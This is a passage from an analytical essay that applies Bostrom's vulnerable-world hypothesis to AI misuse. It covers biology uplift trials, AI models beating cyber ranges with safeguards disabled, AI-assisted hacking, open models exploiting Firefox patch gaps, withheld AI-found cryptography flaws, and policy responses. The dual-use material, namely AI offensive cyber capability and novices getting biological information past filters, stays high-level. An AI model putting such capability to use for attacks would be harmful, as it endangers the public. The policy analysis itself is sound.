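The participants' experience helps explain the result. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not tell. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think less of the models, while the other group became more convinced that a model would have helped.

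Zhang's team and Hong's team used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference between a fourfold gain and a gain of perhaps 40% is due mostly to the kind of work, and perhaps partly to the participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise infers that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It also reports that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from made-to-order DNA, but an accuracy test does not measure whether a novice could follow that guidance.

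The laboratory trial is also dated, because AI models have improved greatly since August 2025 and people have had more practice with them. A repeat with late-2026 models could turn out very differently, and until somebody runs one, the 2025 result is weak evidence about what a novice can do now.

About 6% of novices in the trial's internet group succeeded without any AI. Applying that rate to Bostrom's residual of 8,000 gives about 530 people. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives about 740, and by 2.6 nearly 1,400. These figures are not estimates of how many people could make a biological weapon, because the trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, divided the work into separate tasks, and drew mostly on university students, half of them from biological fields. Still, the size of the residual seems to matter more than the measured uplift. Nobody knows within a factor of ten, or even a hundred,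 how many people are willing, whereas Hong's team could probably rule out an average uplift above 2.6 for the models it tested.

### Cyberattack as a test case

Many people already have powerful hacking tools, so computer crime is the best place to observe something like the residual. Bostrom compares the bombers in his thought experiment to malicious hackers and thinks similar social and psychological factors may drive both.

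The tools have recently become much more powerful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

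By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security and no planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so hardly anyone would be unable to afford one.

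The test conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, no human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Real targets can also be harder. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none of the "elite" ones.

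People who want a model without safeguards have to use a weaker one for now. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed models on The Last Ones. A long test run with one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19. If the same delay applied to Zero Energy, then by around mid-2027 anyone could download a model able to beat it. AISI cautions that its measurements of this gap do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

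### What hackers have done with AI

Cyberattacks did not rise as soon as the tools improved. In September, Martin (2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that an unprecedented rise might be coming, but experts had still not seen one (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

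But three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining network security testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

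These are mostly familiar kinds of attackers doing familiar things faster. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that their tools didn't let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't do without them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase hostile actors' speed and scale but not to change their goals fundamentally. So far, these accounts show no sign of a wave of people who want to destroy things for the sake of it.

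That is only somewhat reassuring about motives, because investigators often don't know who carried out an attack, let alone why. The tools behind the recent rise are also much weaker than the models that beat Zero Energy. According to the NCSC, they are "noisy", meaning that defenders can easily detect them, which would not have mattered in a test without defenders. Someone who wanted to black out a country might have failed with these tools, and the attempt might look like any other break-in.

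The extortionists confirm Bostrom's story more directly. They are on his list of people who would destroy cities, and they do use new tools against hospitals, companies and governments once the tools are cheap. But an extortionist needs a victim who can pay, and usually offers to undo the damage. Holding a city's computers for ransom is also much less extreme than killing its residents. A hacker can work from another country, never see the victims, and face little risk of arrest. So the share of people who would commit a serious cyberattack is probably a generous upper limit on the share who would set off a nuclear bomb.

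The NCSC's account may also bear on how quickly people act. The rise began within about five months after a model first got through The Last Ones, though the attackers were probably not using that model. If people with destructive aims moved as fast as criminals do, Bostrom's 8,000 would attack over a year or two rather than their whole lives. But criminals have a financial reason to hurry, and someone with a private grudge against the world may wait for years.

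### Findings that would change the estimate

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts put the chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years at more than 10%, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These figures can't be turned into an estimate of the residual. A "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is less than a thousandth of either of Bostrom's thresholds. The category also included weapons used by states. And as Saeri and colleagues point out, the figures summarize beliefs, not measured frequencies.

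Better evidence about willingness would have to come from what people do. Bostrom's one in a million is a claim about how many people are willing, so even a dramatic result in a biology trial would not change it. Such a result would imply more attackers because more of the willing people would be able to attack.

| Possible finding | Share of people willing | Share of the willing who are able |
|---|---|---|
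| Attacks meant to kill, with no ransom demand or state behind them, become common as hacking tools spread | Higher | Little change |
| One famous attack of this kind inspires many imitators | Higher | Little change |
| Tens of millions of people have tools that could kill on a large scale, and almost nobody tries | Lower | Little change |
| Novices with current models do far better in a laboratory than novices without | No change | Higher |
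| The same trial, with several hundred people in each group, finds no benefit | No change | Lower than many now fear |
| More people tell a survey that society should burn | Very little change | No change |

The finding in the third row could be informative. If 30 million people had such tools for a year and nobody tried to kill with them, the annual rate of attempts would probably be below one in ten million, by the same rule of thumb used for the nuclear officers. If there were 300 attempts, the rate would be ten in a million, and Bostrom's figure would look too low. Either conclusion would require investigators to recognize attempts, including failed ones, and to allow for people who want to kill but have no interest in computers.

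Even a very low rate in cyberspace would not show what people would do with a weapon that needed only one user. If all eight billion people had such a weapon and one in ten million tried to use it each year, the expected number of attempts in the first year would still be 800.

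## Whether dangerous knowledge can be held back until defences exist

Even a large apocalyptic residual can do little harm before its members get a weapon, or after somebody has built a good defence. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable. Dangerous knowledge therefore only has to stay secret until the defence is built.

In the easy-nukes story, the secret gets out quickly and no defense ever arrives. Real attempts to hold back dangerous knowledge have gone somewhat better.

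### Secrets that scientists tried to keep

Szilard's first appeal for silence failed in 1939, but Bostrom credits him with partial successes before official secrecy began. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee that persuaded journals to hold back papers on fission. Szilard also got Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement useful for building a reactor. German physicists made a similar measurement, got a misleading result and turned to a scarcer material, though historians disagree about how much this slowed them.

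In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western fission researchers had stopped publishing. He guessed from their silence that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The article's author, Howard Morland, had worked out the explanation without access to classified documents. The government relied on an unusual law that makes all information about nuclear weapon design secret as soon as anyone thinks of it. A judge blocked the article in March, but in September a newspaper printed a letter by someone else that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article came out in November. No terrorist group has built a hydrogen bomb since, probably because the materials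 are so hard to get and the engineering is so difficult.

Morland wanted to publish because he thought secrecy let a few approved experts shield the nuclear establishment from criticism. Bostrom mentions another argument for openness, which is that more people can work on countermeasures if they know about the danger. Secrecy doesn't help if it delays the defence as much as the attack.

Biologists faced this problem in December 2011, when a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on bird flu viruses that researchers had altered to spread between mammals. Many flu scientists said people monitoring wild strains needed the details. The board reversed itself in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full by late June. Bostrom suspects the dispute drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have.

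The two later attempts each delayed publication by roughly half a year. The fission secret lasted longer, largely because a wartime government took over from the volunteers. Bostrom calls scientists' attempts to censor themselves "fairly half-hearted and ineffectual", but he notes that the public record contains only the attempts that people found out about, so a completely successful one might never appear in it.

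### The cryptography findings of December 2026

For a while, Anthropic and OpenAI kept a secret of this kind. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on December 5, the companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error won't remove them.

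In September, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) argued that AI-driven mathematics might break public-key encryption, which lets people who have never met communicate privately. On November 28, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026), by the mathematician John D. Cook, noted speculation that AI labs were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. Four days later, the US government announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries.

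The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They haven't published their methods, named the affected systems, or said exactly when they made the discoveries.

The companies could warn people without giving details because a replacement already existed. Cryptographers had spent years preparing "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards. A bank can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, whereas the flu researchers had no such replacement to offer.

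Even so, the warning was confusing. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, in its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The two notices don't contradict each other, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but outsiders couldn't check. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The Rupture Brief also complains, much as Morland did, that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

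Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the evidence supports her. Two rival labs made discoveries of this kind within a few months. They haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, but neither could have assumed it was the only one able to look for weaknesses.

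If five other developers each had an independent 5% chance per month of finding the same weaknesses, the chance that at least one would find them within six months would be about 79%. The announcement may have raised those odds, because every developer now knows that there is something to find, which Flyorov had to infer from the absence of papers.

Bostrom would still object to the claim that holding back is pointless because someone else will make every discovery anyway. He points out that if researchers had no influence on when a discovery arrived, their work would be a waste of time. Even one month can matter if a technology creates a substantial risk every month until defences are ready. In the earlier example of 100,000 people with a civilization-ending weapon, each with a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a year, the chance that someone uses it in a given month is about 0.8%.

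Goldwasser's position and Bostrom's are compatible if defenders learn of a weakness before attackers do. Private research followed by a warning can help defenders act sooner without also speeding up attackers. This works only while the findings stay private and the defenders use the time.

Replacing the world's cryptography is slow. The NSA has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) reported that the agency aimed to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography by 2035. The NSA now wants faster progress, as do British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies, according to Kovacs's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster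 Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Some of the damage will be impossible to undo. The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for whether data will be exposed. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch to safe encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will be exposed. A company that switches in six months but must keep its records private for ten years is safe only if no one can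 break the old encryption for more than ten and a half years.

Broken encryption is not a Type-1 vulnerability, because it would not by itself kill 15% of humanity. The case is also unusually favorable for secrecy, because only two companies and some officials are known to have the findings, the companies wanted to cooperate, and cryptographers had finished a replacement in advance.

### How much time closed models buy

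Even if nobody leaks the findings, others may eventually be able to download a model that can reproduce them. The lag between closed and open-weight models is the best available measure of how long that would take.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag of each major open model as the number of days between its release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best open model, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Three earlier flagship releases had been 71 to 130 days behind. Mozilla, which promotes open software, estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

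The gap in computer security seems to be larger. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, then the best open model in the field, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarized this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so the gap may have changed.

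Suppose that on December 5 the companies had released the models that found the weaknesses. With a lag of three to seven months, a similar model would become available for anyone to download between March and July 2027. That is about when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems, and more than eight years before the end of 2035.

The real delay could well be longer. Raschka counts only from a closed model's public release, but the developer may have had the model for months before that, and companies can keep a model private for as long as they like. An open model with the same benchmark score also might not find the same weaknesses, because finding them the first time may have taken unusual expertise or a lot of computing power. But the delay protects only against people who need an open model. A foreign government might develop its own closed model or steal one, and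 it would have no reason to announce either.

### Limits on models, users and DNA orders

Governments could try to lengthen the delay by restricting open releases. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and declined to impose one. An American ban would not have changed Raschka's figure, because the best open model was Chinese. If Chinese developers had stopped releasing weights and American ones had continued, the delay would have been about 177 days, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was that far behind. A ban by one country would therefore have lengthened the delay by at most about three months.

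Filters on hosted models have the same limit, because a patient plotter who is blocked today can wait a few months for an open model with similar abilities and no filter. They are also imperfect in the meantime, and novices got sensitive biological information from mid-2025 models despite them. Filters are still worth having, because an impulsive attacker may not wait, and because a company that monitors its users may notice a plot before the plotter moves to another model.

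Controls on materials can keep working after this delay ends, because someone who downloads a model still needs a laboratory and DNA. Bostrom recommends better tracking of key biological materials and equipment, and stricter checks on buyers. He would also expand background checks for laboratory staff. American institutions must already vet people who have access to dangerous germs. Bostrom sees two gaps in that system. A bad actor can look for a country with weaker rules, and the system focuses on samples of germs, although information and technology are increasingly the greater concern.

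DNA screening shows how much depends on cooperation between suppliers. Suppose all 38 companies in the MIT study that Amodei cites screened their orders, and each had an independent 5% chance of missing a dangerous one. A buyer who approached all 38 would have an 86% chance of finding at least one that missed the order. If the first company to refuse warned the others, the buyer would usually get only one attempt, with a 5% chance of success.

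The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, and Amodei was still asking for a mandatory rule in January 2026. In this case, defenders knew what to do for more than 15 years but mostly lacked the political will to do it. Keeping AI's capabilities secret for a few more months would not fix that.

### Using the delay to adapt

In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made the best-known case for treating such delays as time to prepare. She observed that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Keeping a dangerous capability scarce would therefore take increasingly intrusive controls, which would come closer to Bostrom's Panopticon. She proposed using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's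 first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability, to strengthen society's defenses.

The cryptography case fits Toner's proposal closely. The labs found a problem early and told the government, which urged everyone else to act quickly. The case also shows the main difficulty, which is that the buffer lasts months while some of the defenses take years. Toner's strategy still needs somebody to keep the most capable models closed for a while, which is a modest form of the restriction she doubts can last.

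The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), preferring resilience (the ability to limit and recover from harm) to policies that try to keep AI in a few hands. They consider such policies hard to enforce and expect them to concentrate power and leave society brittle, since everyone would rely on a few companies' safeguards. They would put most defenses where the harm occurs. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email provider can check the sender, the links and the pattern of messages.

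This is persuasive for fraud and for most hacking. Defenders see thousands of attempts, learn from the ones that succeed, and can tolerate some failures. They could learn much less this way from easy nukes, and almost nothing from a disease that could kill billions in one release. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold gradually enough for institutions to adjust, which is reasonable for most technologies. But Bostrom's hypothesis is about the worst invention in the urn, and we can infer little about that invention from typical ones.

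A supporter of resilience could answer that restrictions eventually fail just as badly against the worst invention. If a secret will get out anyway, a society is better off using the years before it does to build up disease monitoring than to guard the secret. This is a good answer if a workable defense exists.

### Faster science or safer science

The physicist David Deutsch would speed up the growth of knowledge in general. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that all evils come from a lack of knowledge and that, with the right knowledge, people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow. He thinks avoiding everything that might be dangerous would leave civilization helpless against dangers it hadn't foreseen, including natural ones. He expects open societies to keep ahead of their enemies because they allow the criticism that corrects mistakes, but he doesn't promise that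 people will solve any particular problem in time.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more selective. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he called for speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, which he named "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. He likes defenses that don't need a central authority to decide who is dangerous, so his program would avoid much of what critics dislike about the Panopticon.

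Buterin's idea resembles Bostrom's older principle of differential technological development, which recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom notes that this makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order of invention still matters. He wants to promote protective work such as outbreak monitoring and air filtration.

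A simple model shows where Deutsch and Buterin differ. Suppose scientists, at the present pace, would discover a dangerous weapon in 10 years and a defense in 11. Building the defense everywhere would then take another 3 years, however fast the science went. The last column uses the same 100,000 people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of attacking per year, and assumes a single attack is enough.

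| Pace of research | Weapon discovered | Defense in place | Years exposed | Risk while exposed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Present pace | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 33% |
| All research twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 8.5 | 3.5 | 30% |
| All research ten times as fast | Year 1 | Year 4.1 | 3.1 | 27% |
| Only defensive research twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 8.5 | 0 | 0% |

Deutsch is right that faster science can reduce the danger by shortening the wait between the weapon and the defense. In this example the gain is small, because most of the exposure comes from the time needed to build the defense, which better science doesn't shorten. Doubling the pace of only the defensive research eliminates the exposure, but researchers would have to know which work is defensive and be able to design the protection before seeing the weapon. Both conditions will often fail. For example, research on how a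 virus spreads can help people design both vaccines and weapons.

Bostrom replies to both men that some defenses may be far harder to invent than the weapons they are meant to stop, and that attackers may keep the advantage even once technology has developed about as far as it can. In that case, the defense in the model would never arrive, and doubling the pace of all research would only bring the weapon five years sooner. Deutsch could answer, correctly, that nobody knows in advance which defenses are impossible, but for the same reason he can't rule out Bostrom's case.

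In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin suggested that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. He presented this as a fallback in case weaker measures proved insufficient. It would still be a global restriction that somebody would have to enforce.

### Patching a browser and stopping a pandemic

The adaptation view is most promising for software, because a company can write a fix once and copy it to every user almost for free. AI also helps defenders find flaws. But publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

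Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's code, including security fixes, before the updated version reaches users. In Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, GLM-5.3 used those changes to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that the model did this autonomously in a controlled test, and that more than 200 million people use Firefox. So an open model several months behind the best closed ones could still produce an attack before an existing fix reaches users.

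Some people install updates late. If half of the remaining users installed an update each week, 12.5 million of 200 million would still be exposed after four weeks. The attackers in Britain's autumn rise in AI-assisted hacking exploited weaknesses that were already known.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) examines a rush of serious software flaws that came to light in October 2026, which some people called "Black October". Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks defenders have brought in more people and money to repair the internet, and he sees reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working. He expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. If he is right, the outcome will be costly and unpleasant but far from devastating, because flawed programs can be repaired after an attack and companies can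 restore their data from backups.

Pandemic defense is much slower. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first countries approved fully tested vaccines that December. It took about two years from the sequence's publication to vaccinate half of the world's people. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. Even that could be too slow for a fast-spreading disease. If cases kept doubling every five days, 100 cases would become about 100 million in 100 days.

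Defences already in place when an outbreak starts avoid this race. If each infected person would normally infect *R* others, the outbreak shrinks once people reduce transmission by more than 1 − 1/*R*. With an *R* of 3, transmission must fall by more than two-thirds. Three independent measures that each cut transmission by 35%, such as cleaner air, good masks and early isolation, would together leave each case infecting about 0.8 other people on average. With an *R* of 10, transmission must fall by more than 90%, and the same three measures would leave each case infecting nearly three others.

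As with the post-quantum standards, people can adopt air filtration and masks without knowing the details of the threat. Nobody would have to publish a dangerous virus to justify installing filters in schools. But getting the equipment into homes, hospitals and workplaces in poor countries as well as rich ones would probably take years. If the only warning is the few months between a closed model and an open one, most of that work has to begin before there is evidence from any model that it is necessary.
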